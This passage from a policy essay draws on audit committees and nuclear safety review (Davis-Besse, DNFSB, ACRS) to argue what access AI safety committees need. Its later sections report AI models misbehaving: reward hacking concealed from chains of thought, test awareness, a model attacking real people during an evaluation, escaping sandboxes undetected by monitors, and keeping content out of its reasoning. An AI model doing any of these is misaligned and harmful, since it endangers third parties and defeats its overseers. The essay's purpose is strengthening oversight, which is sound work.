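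Disputes were a weak point too. The auditors told Cohen and colleagues that they and management often tried to settle contentious issues before the committee heard about them, and that committees often played a passive role when a dispute did reach them. Settling an issue early can be sensible, since a committee can't resolve every disagreement about a number, but the committee then sees only the compromise and cannot tell how much the auditor had to concede.

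In *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 members of US audit committees about six areas of their work. Many members tried hard to monitor the company and to avoid joining committees that existed for show, but the researchers found ceremonial behaviour alongside real monitoring in all six areas. Answers differed notably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those appointed before and after the 2002 Act.

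Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed a smaller group, 22 experienced directors, for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. These directors were more favourable to the reforms and reported that the Act had strengthened the committee's monitoring. But directors have a reason to think well of their own committees, just as auditors may resent clients who pressure them. None of these interview studies can show how many accounting failures the new powers prevented.

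Auditors repeated the complaint in a later study, however, which the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes. The study was based on interviews with 21 partners at the largest firms, who averaged nearly 27 years of experience. They too saw committees as more diligent and capable than in earlier eras, but they reported that the chief executive or chief financial officer often still had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor, and that management and the auditor typically resolved contentious issues before they reached the committee.

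Committee members see the handling of disputes more favourably than auditors do. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025) covers 237 respondents, most of them on the boards of large US public companies. They were overwhelmingly satisfied that their committees dealt effectively with disagreements between management and the auditor. This is compatible with what the auditors said, because a committee that hears only about settled disputes has little reason to be dissatisfied. Deloitte is an audit firm and the Center for Audit Quality represents the profession, so neither is a neutral judge of how well the system works.

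A safety committee should require independent evaluators to report any serious disagreement with management, including any they have since settled, and to state their original position. Otherwise the committee may learn that everyone agrees a model is safe without learning that the evaluator first wanted three more weeks of testing.

### How often committees look past management

There is little public data on how often audit committees hire their own advisers. The closest evidence concerns how they assess their auditors, a task where outside advice would be useful. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors, spoke to more than 250 committee chairs for *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). Of these chairs, 81 percent said they assessed their auditor at least once a year. They most often mentioned discussing the auditor with management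 and fellow committee members. They also used surveys, the audit firm's self-assessment, and outside data such as inspection reports. The main methods they reported did not include hiring an adviser.

Audit committees have reason to ask management about the auditor, because the finance team deals with the auditor every week and knows whether the staff are competent, while the committee sees a few senior partners several times a year. It is still an odd way to judge someone whose job is to check management's work, and an auditor who asks awkward questions may score badly. A safety committee would be in the same position with an evaluator who works inside the developer. The developer's researchers would know the evaluator far better than the committee would, and their opinion would be useful but biased.

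Committees also rely on management when deciding whether the auditor may sell the company other services, which could compromise the auditor's independence. The law requires the committee to approve these services in advance. According to the PCAOB, chairs use management's information about the proposed work's scope, cost and effect on independence to decide. Directors are legally protected when they rely on officers, so they have little reason to look beyond that information.

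Audit committee chairs do not always read outside information, even when it is free. Only 65 percent of the chairs had reviewed their audit firm's latest inspection report or related information on the PCAOB's website. These chairs had accepted an invitation to talk to the regulator, so the figure for all committees may well be lower. Many of the chairs learned about inspections mainly from the audit firm's own slides or summaries. An AI safety committee may likewise not read a published critical report on an evaluator or a model unless reading it is somebody's job.

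Some of the chairs' habits are worth copying. The chairs valued frequent contact with the auditor, including calls before meetings, private sessions, and calls from audit partners when a problem came up between meetings. Many regularly reviewed whistleblower reports and investigations. These habits cost little and get information to the committee sooner than a quarterly meeting would.

Quarterly audit committee meetings averaged two hours and 28 minutes in the 2025 survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, down from two hours and 44 minutes the year before. Enron's audit committee meetings generally lasted one to two hours. Of the survey's respondents, 88 percent thought they had enough time for their agendas, but 40 percent chose better presentations from management as a way to make meetings more effective, and 29 percent chose better reading material beforehand.

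### Where the comparison breaks down

Most questions in financial auditing have agreed answers. Accounting rules determine how a company records a sale or a debt, and the auditor applies them to a defined set of accounts for a defined period. AI safety evaluations have no comparable rules or defined scope. Two competent evaluators may test different checkpoints of a model, and may disagree about which dangers to test for, how hard to try to elicit them, and what result would be acceptable. A committee that hires an evaluator may therefore not know how much to rely on a favourable report.

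Even in accounting, problems tend to arise where the rules are unclear. At a 2001 presentation to Enron's audit committee, the company's secretary noted areas where "accounting rules have not kept up w/ the Company's practices". In those areas, the auditor had no firm rule to cite in refusing Enron, and neither did the committee in overruling the auditor. Frontier AI developers face similarly unclear rules most of the time. Their safety committees will have to argue about judgement more than audit committees do, and will have fewer rules to cite when management disagrees.

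Audit committees struggle to oversee subjects outside the accounts. In 2009 research summarised by the NC State ERM Initiative, members felt least effective at overseeing subjects such as information technology and fraud, and thought the information they received on them was poor. The partners in the American Accounting Association summary reported that committees often depend on the auditor to educate them about cybersecurity because their own expertise is limited. The *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, from Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, found that 82 percent of respondents described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70 percent named technology as the skill their committees most needed. An AI developer that simply added model safety to its audit committee's duties would be giving the work to people who mostly say they are not ready for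 it.

A drafter adapting Rule 10A-3 also has to account for the missing standards. If a charter only replaces "auditor" with "independent evaluator", the committee can choose and pay the evaluator, but management can still narrow the work by deciding which model to hand over and which tests count. An auditor can usually appeal to accounting standards when a client tries that. Without such standards, a safety evaluator needs the committee to settle the scope of the work in writing before testing starts.

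## What nuclear safety review shows about part-time outside members

An AI safety committee's work is more like nuclear safety review than financial auditing. Nuclear reviewers also have to understand a complicated technical system and judge how it might fail, sometimes in ways nobody has seen before. Their organisations vary, from company boards that meet periodically to a government agency with its own inspectors at the sites. The table compares four US bodies.

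| Body | Who sets its terms | Who funds it | How it learns about a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse's company review board | The plant's owner | The plant's owner | Regular meetings, typically not at the plant during shutdowns |
| Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee | California's legislature and utilities regulator | The utilities regulator must ensure its funding | Annual examinations and additional site visits |
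| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Congress | Congress | Inspectors at the sites and requests for information |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Congress, the president and the nuclear regulator | The nuclear regulator | Briefings from the regulator's staff and from industry |

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the head of the reactor vessel, the thick steel lid that helps keep the cooling water in, when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a hole in the steel around it. Boric acid in water leaking through the crack had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold back the pressurised water, which it was not designed to do.

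The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, appointed a task force to find out why nobody had caught the damage sooner. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the event was preventable and that the plant, the wider industry and the NRC itself were at fault.

The plant's staff had repeated warnings. They found boric acid on the head when the plant shut down to refuel in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Acid particles also clogged the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The company blamed a change it had made to some valve piping and reversed it in May 1999, but staff had to clean the coolers another 11 times before the 2002 shutdown.

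The filters on the radiation monitors clogged too, and staff who used to replace them monthly sometimes had to replace them daily. From May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material. A laboratory found iron oxide in it and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

Staff had also seen boric acid corrode a valve at the plant in 1998, so badly that one nut dissolved completely and another lost 93 percent of its metal. In May 2001 a plant engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of serious corrosion. A year before the workshop, a colleague had filed a report about red, lava-like boric acid coming out of openings around the reactor head.

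### What the review board and other reviewers did

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, had a nuclear review board to look at the plant's safety from outside its daily management. In 2001 the board correctly noted that an active leak was clogging the air coolers, but according to the NRC, the plant's staff already knew this. The board had received information about the leak but added nothing to what the staff could have told it.

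At an August 2002 meeting, FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said the board met regularly but typically not at the plant during outages, because staff were "too busy with outage" (transcript in NRC 2002). Staff inspected and cleaned the reactor head during outages, so board members were typically away when they could most easily have looked at it. Myers was considering bringing some of them in during outages to assess the work, and doubted that many other companies did so.

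An AI safety committee could easily end up with the same schedule. The weeks before a release are the busiest for the evaluation team, so management will want the committee to visit afterwards. By then the team will have settled its disagreements about the results and started on the next model.

A visitor during the 2000 outage might have noticed problems that the company's quality auditors missed. Workers took away the cleaning equipment after one day without consulting the engineer leading the job, and put the head back on the reactor on schedule. Some managers knew that acid remained on it. The auditors nevertheless praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly. They had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or viewed the videotapes.

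Any review board member who read that audit would have had good reason to think the head was clean. The audit looked like independent confirmation because it came from a separate department, but the auditors had only repeated the original account. An evaluator who assesses an AI model from the developer's write-up, without reading the transcripts, would give a committee the same false assurance.

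Until 2000 the plant also had an Independent Safety Engineering Group, made up of its own engineers. In 1999 the group found several weaknesses in the plant's handling of leaks, but the task force saw no improvement as a result. Before the 2000 outage, the company asked the group to review another delay in cutting larger access openings in the structure around the head, which would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. Mario DeStefano, who worked on FENOC's investigation, said the group seemed uneasy and asked whether the plant could do the work sooner, but agreed to the delay. FENOC disbanded the group that year and gave its work to the quality department.

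The company deferred those openings at least 11 times, mainly because of their cost. A reviewer who saw only the latest request would probably have thought one more delay harmless, but with the full list they would have asked why the plant had never done the work. A safety committee should therefore ask for the history of any safety measure that management wants to postpone.

### Why access was not enough

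The NRC had far better access to Davis-Besse than any part-time board could expect, but it also missed the hole. Its resident inspectors worked at the plant and knew about the leak's symptoms, which their supervisor recorded in a daily logbook for about three years. In spring 2000 the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the head but did not tell the supervisor or follow up. Another NRC inspector examined tests of a weld on the head the same week the plant filmed heavy deposits there, but later did not recall seeing any acid.

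The plant's own staff had even more access than the review board, so more documents or visits alone would not have led the board to the hole. To find it, someone had to connect the rust in the filters, the clogged coolers and the deposits on the head, and know enough about corrosion to see what they meant together.

Few people at the plant did. Many believed that acid on the hot head would dry into harmless crystals. Industry engineers had warned in a 1993 report that leaking nozzles could corrode the head, but one Davis-Besse engineer had never read it, and another, who had been responsible for evaluating acid corrosion, did not remember that it discussed the subject. The industry engineers were also too optimistic, predicting that corrosion could continue for six years before the head breached the engineering code's limits. Later tests suggested that acid from a leaking nozzle could remove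 about four inches of steel a year, enough to go through the head in about 20 months, which is less than the time between two outages. Some people at the NRC knew of the tests, but most of its staff did not recognise their significance.

One corrosion specialist with time to review the plant's records and videotapes might have done more than several extra board meetings. The plant had been losing people who could do such work, as its engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Of its 21 system engineers, 11 had less than three years' experience in the role. The engineer who coordinated the corrosion programme was also responsible for several other plant systems.

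Management's priorities made things worse. The task force found too much emphasis on production, and one manager admitted that the schedule had influenced the decision not to clean the head completely. FENOC's own *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) lists an inadequate focus on nuclear safety and a habit of treating symptoms rather than causes among the reasons for the damage.

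The same slides include survey results that would have reassured most overseers. In January 2002, less than two months before the discovery, 92 percent of workers said they felt free to take safety or quality concerns to management, up from 80 percent in 1999. The hole had already formed by then, or nearly had. By August 2002 the figure was back to 80 percent, and only 39 percent of workers thought management cared more about such concerns than about cost and schedule. Workers can feel free to raise concerns and still fail to recognise a danger, so a safety committee should be careful with surveys of this kind.

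The task force learned that someone had raised a concern about how thoroughly the plant cleaned the head in 2000. The ombudsman, the plant's official for employee concerns, had apparently not handled it as the procedure required. A direct route to the review board might have brought the concern to people outside management, but they would still have had to understand why a partly cleaned head was dangerous.

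Pressure from the regulator led to the discovery. After inspectors found severe nozzle cracks at another plant in 2001, the NRC recommended that similar plants inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait for its next outage in spring 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to shut FENOC's plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. The inspections found the cracks, and the repairs exposed the hole.

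Luck played a part, because the NRC was looking for cracked nozzles and had not expected a hole in the reactor vessel head. Still, the episode suggests that overseers can catch a failure they didn't predict, but that to do so they need the power to insist on an inspection management would rather postpone. A safety committee that can require an evaluation before release may learn about dangers none of its members thought of.

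In response, FENOC promised to strengthen the review board. It also set up a panel, mostly of industry experts, to advise on restarting the plant. Myers called the panel independent and said the company would not ask to restart until the panel was comfortable. However, the panel reported to Myers and two other senior executives. It may have given frank advice, but the executives would have heard it first and could have decided how to present it to others.

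### Britain's requirement for an independent member

In Britain, a nuclear company's licence requires it to have a nuclear safety committee. Under licence condition 13, described in *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the company must refer matters of nuclear safety to the committee for advice. At least one member must be independent of the company's operations, and the committee cannot meet without an independent member present.

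The attendance rule would be easy to copy, and it prevents management from scheduling an important discussion for a day when the only outsider is away. But one outsider among company staff can easily lose an argument, and a committee that waits for referrals depends on the company to recognise which matters need review. ONR does expect committees to take a broad view of everything that affects safety. It also cautions its inspectors that a company's compliance with the condition does not necessarily mean the committee is effective, and the same caution applies to what AI developers publish on their governance pages.

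### The Diablo Canyon committee

California has set up an outside committee for a single plant, Diablo Canyon. The plant's owner appoints none of the committee's three expert members. Under *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*, the governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one. They choose from at most three candidates nominated by the president of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities. Members serve staggered three-year terms, according to CPUC, so no single official can replace the whole committee at once.

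Splitting the appointments among three officials gives the committee only limited protection, because the CPUC's president draws up every list of candidates. A governor who wanted a tougher member could not appoint someone left off the list. An AI developer that adopted this model would need to keep its chief executive from controlling the nominations.

The committee may examine the plant every year and make additional site visits. A plant can prepare for the annual examination because it is predictable. The additional visits let members see the plant during events such as outages, when Davis-Besse's review board typically stayed away. For an AI safety committee, the nearest equivalent would be a yearly review of the developer's safety work plus the right to observe testing of any model.

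These rights go back to a 1988 CPUC decision. The CPUC had set up the committee by its own order and could presumably have abolished it the same way. In 2022 the California Legislature's *SB 846* established the committee in statute and required the CPUC to ensure its funding. When the CPUC considers a new member, it treats the committee's continuing costs as already funded, so nobody can block an appointment by saying there is no money for it.

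The law also requires the committee to continue for as long as the danger does, at least until the plant has stopped operating and all the spent fuel on the site is in dry storage. AI safety committees tend to concentrate on releases, but a model can stay in use for years afterwards, and its weights remain valuable to thieves even after the developer withdraws it. A drafter could similarly keep the committee's rights over a model in force until the developer has retired it and secured or deleted its weights.

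Diablo Canyon's committee can only make recommendations. It has also not faced a near-accident like the one at Davis-Besse, so its legal terms are better evidence of how to protect a panel from the company than of how much a protected panel will notice.

### The dispute over Order 140.1

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal agency that reviews safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons and cleanup facilities. Some of its staff work at the sites, so it doesn't have to wait for a site visit. In 2018 it had about 100 full-time employees, including eight resident inspectors at five sites, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. Its staff watch delicate work such as the handling of nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, according to HSToday.

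The Board can recommend actions to the department but cannot order them, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. This arrangement works only if the Board knows enough about a site to make a recommendation that would be embarrassing to reject, so access to information matters even more to the Board than it would to a regulator that can close a facility.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its officials and contractors dealt with the Board. Private contractors run most of the sites. According to DNFSB's *Staff Assessment of Major Changes*, the order newly required them to pass every request from the Board to a departmental liaison at the site, and to answer only when the liaison formally told them to. The order also restricted the Board's access to unapproved drafts and to meetings where officials were still discussing what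 to do.

Officials usually defend limits on access to drafts by saying that people write more frankly when no overseer will read their first thoughts. They have a point, because some researchers would stop writing rough notes about an AI model if every note went to the safety committee. But a final document may leave out an objection that appeared in an early draft, and officials may already have made the decision by the time they approve the document. A reasonable compromise might let overseers read drafts on safety questions but not publish them.

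Other parts of the order narrowed the Board's remit. DNFSB's *Board Concerns with Order 140.1* explains that the department defined "public health and safety" to include only people outside a site's boundaries, which excluded workers at the site. The order also exempted facilities that the department placed in its lower hazard categories. On request, the Board could see the information behind such a classification, but it did not have access to the facility itself.

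An AI developer could restrict a safety committee in much the same way without refusing it any documents. If the charter defined safety as the prevention of harm to the public, management could argue that internal deployment was outside the committee's remit. If the committee could examine only high-risk models, management could decide which models those were. The committee would then see a memo explaining why a model was low-risk but have no right to test the model.

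The Board objected that the department had no authority to set these limits. Congress had given the Board ready access to the facilities, staff and information it considered necessary, and the Board argued that under the Atomic Energy Act, it was the one to decide what fell within its oversight role, not the department. Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette read the order differently, but no Board member agreed with his interpretation. All of them feared losing access to important facilities, documents and staff.

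The Board took the dispute to public hearings. Energy Communities Alliance's *Nuclear safety board holds hearing with DOE on role of oversight* (2018) describes one on November 28, 2018, where members questioned two department officials about how sites were applying the order. An AI safety committee bound by a confidentiality agreement could not hold such a hearing. Its members could complain to management or resign, but the public might never learn why. The committee's terms should at least allow it to announce that management has denied it information, even if it cannot reveal what the information was.

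Congress then sided with the Board by amending the access clause in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, and the department replaced the order in June 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Safety* (2020) that the 2018 order had restricted access in ways the original law did not and had departed from long-standing practice. According to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020), concerns remained that the new order would hinder the Board's oversight, and GAO urged the two agencies to agree in writing on how they would work together.

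The Board won most of the argument, but getting the order replaced took about two years, even with a statute, a staff and allies in Congress. An AI safety committee can't count on having any of these. A frontier developer may also release several generations of models in two years, so a committee would need a much faster remedy, such as an automatic delay to a release until a dispute over access is resolved.

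The statute's wording helped the Board by letting it decide what was necessary. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar advantage when it disagrees with the company about which resources are reasonable. A charter should also bar management from using internal policies to narrow the rights it contains, since the department restricted the Board through an order about the department's own staff and contractors.

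DOE's current guidance, the *Desk Reference*, accepts that the Board and its staff may see any information they consider necessary for oversight. But they can request only information that already exists, and can't make the department write a new document. Full-time engineers can partly overcome this limit by analysing the raw records themselves. Part-time committee members usually can't, so they need an explicit right to have the company or an outside evaluator carry out new work.

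### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards consists of part-time experts who advise the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act, as quoted in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The committee also reviews safety studies and applications for reactor licences. NRC staff support its members, so they don't have to work through an application alone.

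The committee's members learn about a plant mostly from people who have examined it. In April 2002, a month after the discovery of damage at Davis-Besse, seven members met to discuss it, with a senior staff engineer in attendance. The NRC's published agenda lists presentations from its staff, members of its inspection team and industry representatives. Few AI safety committees could call on so many informed speakers at such short notice.

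Before the discovery, hearing from both the regulator and the industry would have been less useful as a check, because both held the same mistaken view. The NRC had agreed with the industry in 1993 that workers would notice leaking nozzles long before serious corrosion set in, and had never independently verified several of the assumptions behind that view. When a developer and an outside evaluator both tell a safety committee that a model is safe, the members should ask whether the evaluator tested the developer's main assumptions or adopted them.

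The committee's legal mandate also protected it less than it might have expected. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the NRC, part of a push to license new reactors faster. The order required the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions "to the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations", and required the committee to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that were truly novel or noteworthy (Federal Register, 2025).

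One argument for this is that part-time experts have limited hours, which shouldn't be spent on a routine licence renewal if a new reactor design is waiting. But Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, saw a contradiction in the order. He told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had expanded its membership and expertise precisely to deal with new designs, and would now have to shed members.

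The committee still existed in March 2026, when the NRC listed a chairman, a vice chairman and a member-at-large. It was carrying out the order by concentrating on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. The law protected the committee's existence by giving it a duty, but the duty as the NRC quotes it doesn't specify how many members or staff the committee needs, which left room for cuts. An AI safety committee whose charter describes only its tasks would be vulnerable to similar cuts.

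Limiting a committee to novel issues also means that someone must decide what is novel before the committee looks at it. The corrosion at Davis-Besse would have been unlikely to qualify, because US plants had been reporting damage from leaks of this kind for more than 30 years. The 2025 limit covers permits and licences, so it would not have applied directly to a leak at an operating plant. But an AI safety committee that reviewed only models with new capabilities could similarly miss a weakness in the safeguards that staff had known about for several releases and kept postponing work on.

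## Deciding which models and evaluation results the committee can examine

A charter that lets a committee "review" every model must also define what a review includes. The developer could give the committee a ten-page summary, the test records behind it, or access to the model itself. The table lists five levels of access, starting with the least intrusive.

| Level | What the committee or its testers get | Question it can answer |
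|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summaries and safety cases | Does management's argument hold together? |
| 2 | Full results, with transcripts, failed runs and test methods | Does the evidence support the argument? |
| 3 | Use of unreleased models, with raw chains of thought | How does the model behave in tests that management did not choose? |
| 4 | Examination of a model's internals, or further training of it, in a secure environment | Does the model have abilities or tendencies that ordinary tests miss? |
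| 5 | A copy of the weights | What can testers find without the developer's cooperation? |

In 2024, when Casper and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, most outside audits of leading models were "black-box", meaning the auditors could send a model questions and read its answers but could not look inside it. Some developers have since given outside testers far more access.

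### Summaries and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes roughly this form. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims) makes eight numbered claims, the first being that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than Anthropic believes.

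A committee member can use such a document to ask, for instance, how the conclusion would change if one claim were false. But the member can't tell from it whether the evidence is accurate or complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the same difficulty when it reviewed this section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight".

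METR had more information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, because Anthropic shared non-public material. The report argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a survey on use of the model had counted one missing answer as negative. It also criticised the survey's small sample, in which a single answer matters more.

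METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. A committee that saw only the report might have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. That would have done no harm in this case, but the committee could have trusted the same kind of survey again for a more capable model.

### Full results, transcripts and failed runs

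The committee's staff can check a summary against the tests behind it if they have the full results. They need the methods as well as the scores, because a model may score zero on a dangerous task either because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or only one attempt.

A charter should explicitly mention failed runs, because staff often discard them for innocent reasons. When a test crashes, they naturally fix the software and run it again. But occasionally a test crashes because the model did something its designers had not expected, such as deleting a file the test needed.

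Asking for complete transcripts can help even before anyone outside reads them, because staff may find missed incidents while gathering the records. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

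Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. A committee could not read that many records, so it needs the right to search them with its own tools as well as to receive copies. Its staff might prefer to search with another developer's model, since Anthropic used Claude to check Claude's behavior.

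### What 200 clean tests can prove

A simple calculation shows how much transcripts can change the meaning of a result. Suppose a summary reports no bad behaviour in 200 tests. If the model behaves badly in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^200. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5 percent

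If the true failure rate were above about 1.5 percent, 200 clean runs in a row would have been less than 5 percent likely. A committee might find that reassuring for many purposes.

Now suppose the transcripts show that the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the runs, or 192 of them. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. If only the other eight runs are informative, the bound becomes:

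*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31 percent

The tests and their results are the same, but the bound is about 20 times higher.

This combination is illustrative, since the 200 tests are invented and only the 96 percent comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and could believe it and still behave normally. The 31 percent is therefore a pessimistic extreme, not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves.

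A committee that sees these transcripts could ask for more tests, but if only 4 percent of runs are informative, the developer would need 5,000 clean runs to restore a bound of 1.5 percent. The money would probably be better spent on making the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

The discount applies only to clean runs. If the model had done something harmful in one of the 192 runs, management might say that the model knew the situation was not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

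### Using unreleased models

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI also show what testers can learn by running a model themselves. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with something that other people's systems depend on) against real people who had no part in the test. The original transcript could show what the model did and the reasons it wrote down, but not what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

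The investigators therefore built simulated versions of the evaluation and ran the model in them. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The investigators also asked it direct questions about the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it answered that an attack would harm real people. They got similar results with other developers' models. A committee that could only read records would have had to largely accept the model's stated reasons.

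Four developers have already given an outside organisation access of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided:

- use of their most capable internal models at the time, including raw chains of thought;
- non-public information about what those models could do;
- information on how the company used and monitored AI internally;
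- information on how fast its AI was progressing.

METR assessed each company as a whole, without waiting for a particular model's release, and designed the exercise so it could be repeated periodically. This suits internal deployment, which may not involve a release.

Other terms were weaker. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could leave the pilot without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. They could also require METR to redact or anonymise such information, and METR noted these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

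A safety committee shouldn't let the developer keep the option to leave, since the developer will be most tempted to use it when the findings are bad. But the list of what the companies provided is a good starting point for negotiations, because management will find it hard to justify denying its own committee access that the company, or a close competitor, has already given to outsiders.

### How far to trust a chain of thought

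Raw chains of thought are valuable because models often write down what they are about to do. But a developer can, even by accident, train a model to write down less of this without changing what it does.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) argue against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, citing an example that Google reported in October 2026. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly.

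The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61 percent, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

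Someone who read only the chains of thought would have seen a large improvement. To catch the problem, they would have needed to compare the reasoning with the solutions, or know that the penalty applied to the reasoning. A committee should therefore ask, for every model, whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. A developer with proper training records should be able to answer in a day.

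Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models AISI had tested earlier could only manage problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

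Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the trend to continue. This OpenAI study used two indirect measures: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. It found that getting better at predicting text helps a base model reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can increase a model's control over what it writes in one. The study acknowledges that both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate a problem that makes its own models harder to oversee.

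Checking a model's actions instead of its reasoning is only a partial solution. AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Even so, a right to transcripts and chains of thought will probably be less useful in two years than it is now, and a charter written today should also cover a model's internals.

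### Looking inside a model

As a model works, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. Testers can use interpretability tools to try to work out what these numbers represent, such as whether the model is treating its situation as a test. They can also train a copy of the model further. If the model scores badly on a dangerous task but the copy scores very well after a little extra training, the model probably already had the ability.

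Anthropic has used such tools to study the question in the example of 200 tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

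If the same proportion applied to the 200 clean tests, 114 would remain informative and the upper bound would be about 2.6 percent, much closer to the original 1.5 percent than to 31 percent. But the 43 percent comes from a different set of tests, so this is another illustration.

The 43 percent figure is also incomplete because, as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Awareness might have made the model more cautious, or more willing to take risks because the situation seemed unreal. A committee could ask for the missing experiment, in which testers use the internal readings to suppress the model's awareness of a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

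Testers have to do this work in a secure environment, because further training can remove a model's safeguards and make it more dangerous than the version the company plans to release. They should delete the altered copy when they finish and keep the record of what it did.

### Does the committee need the weights?

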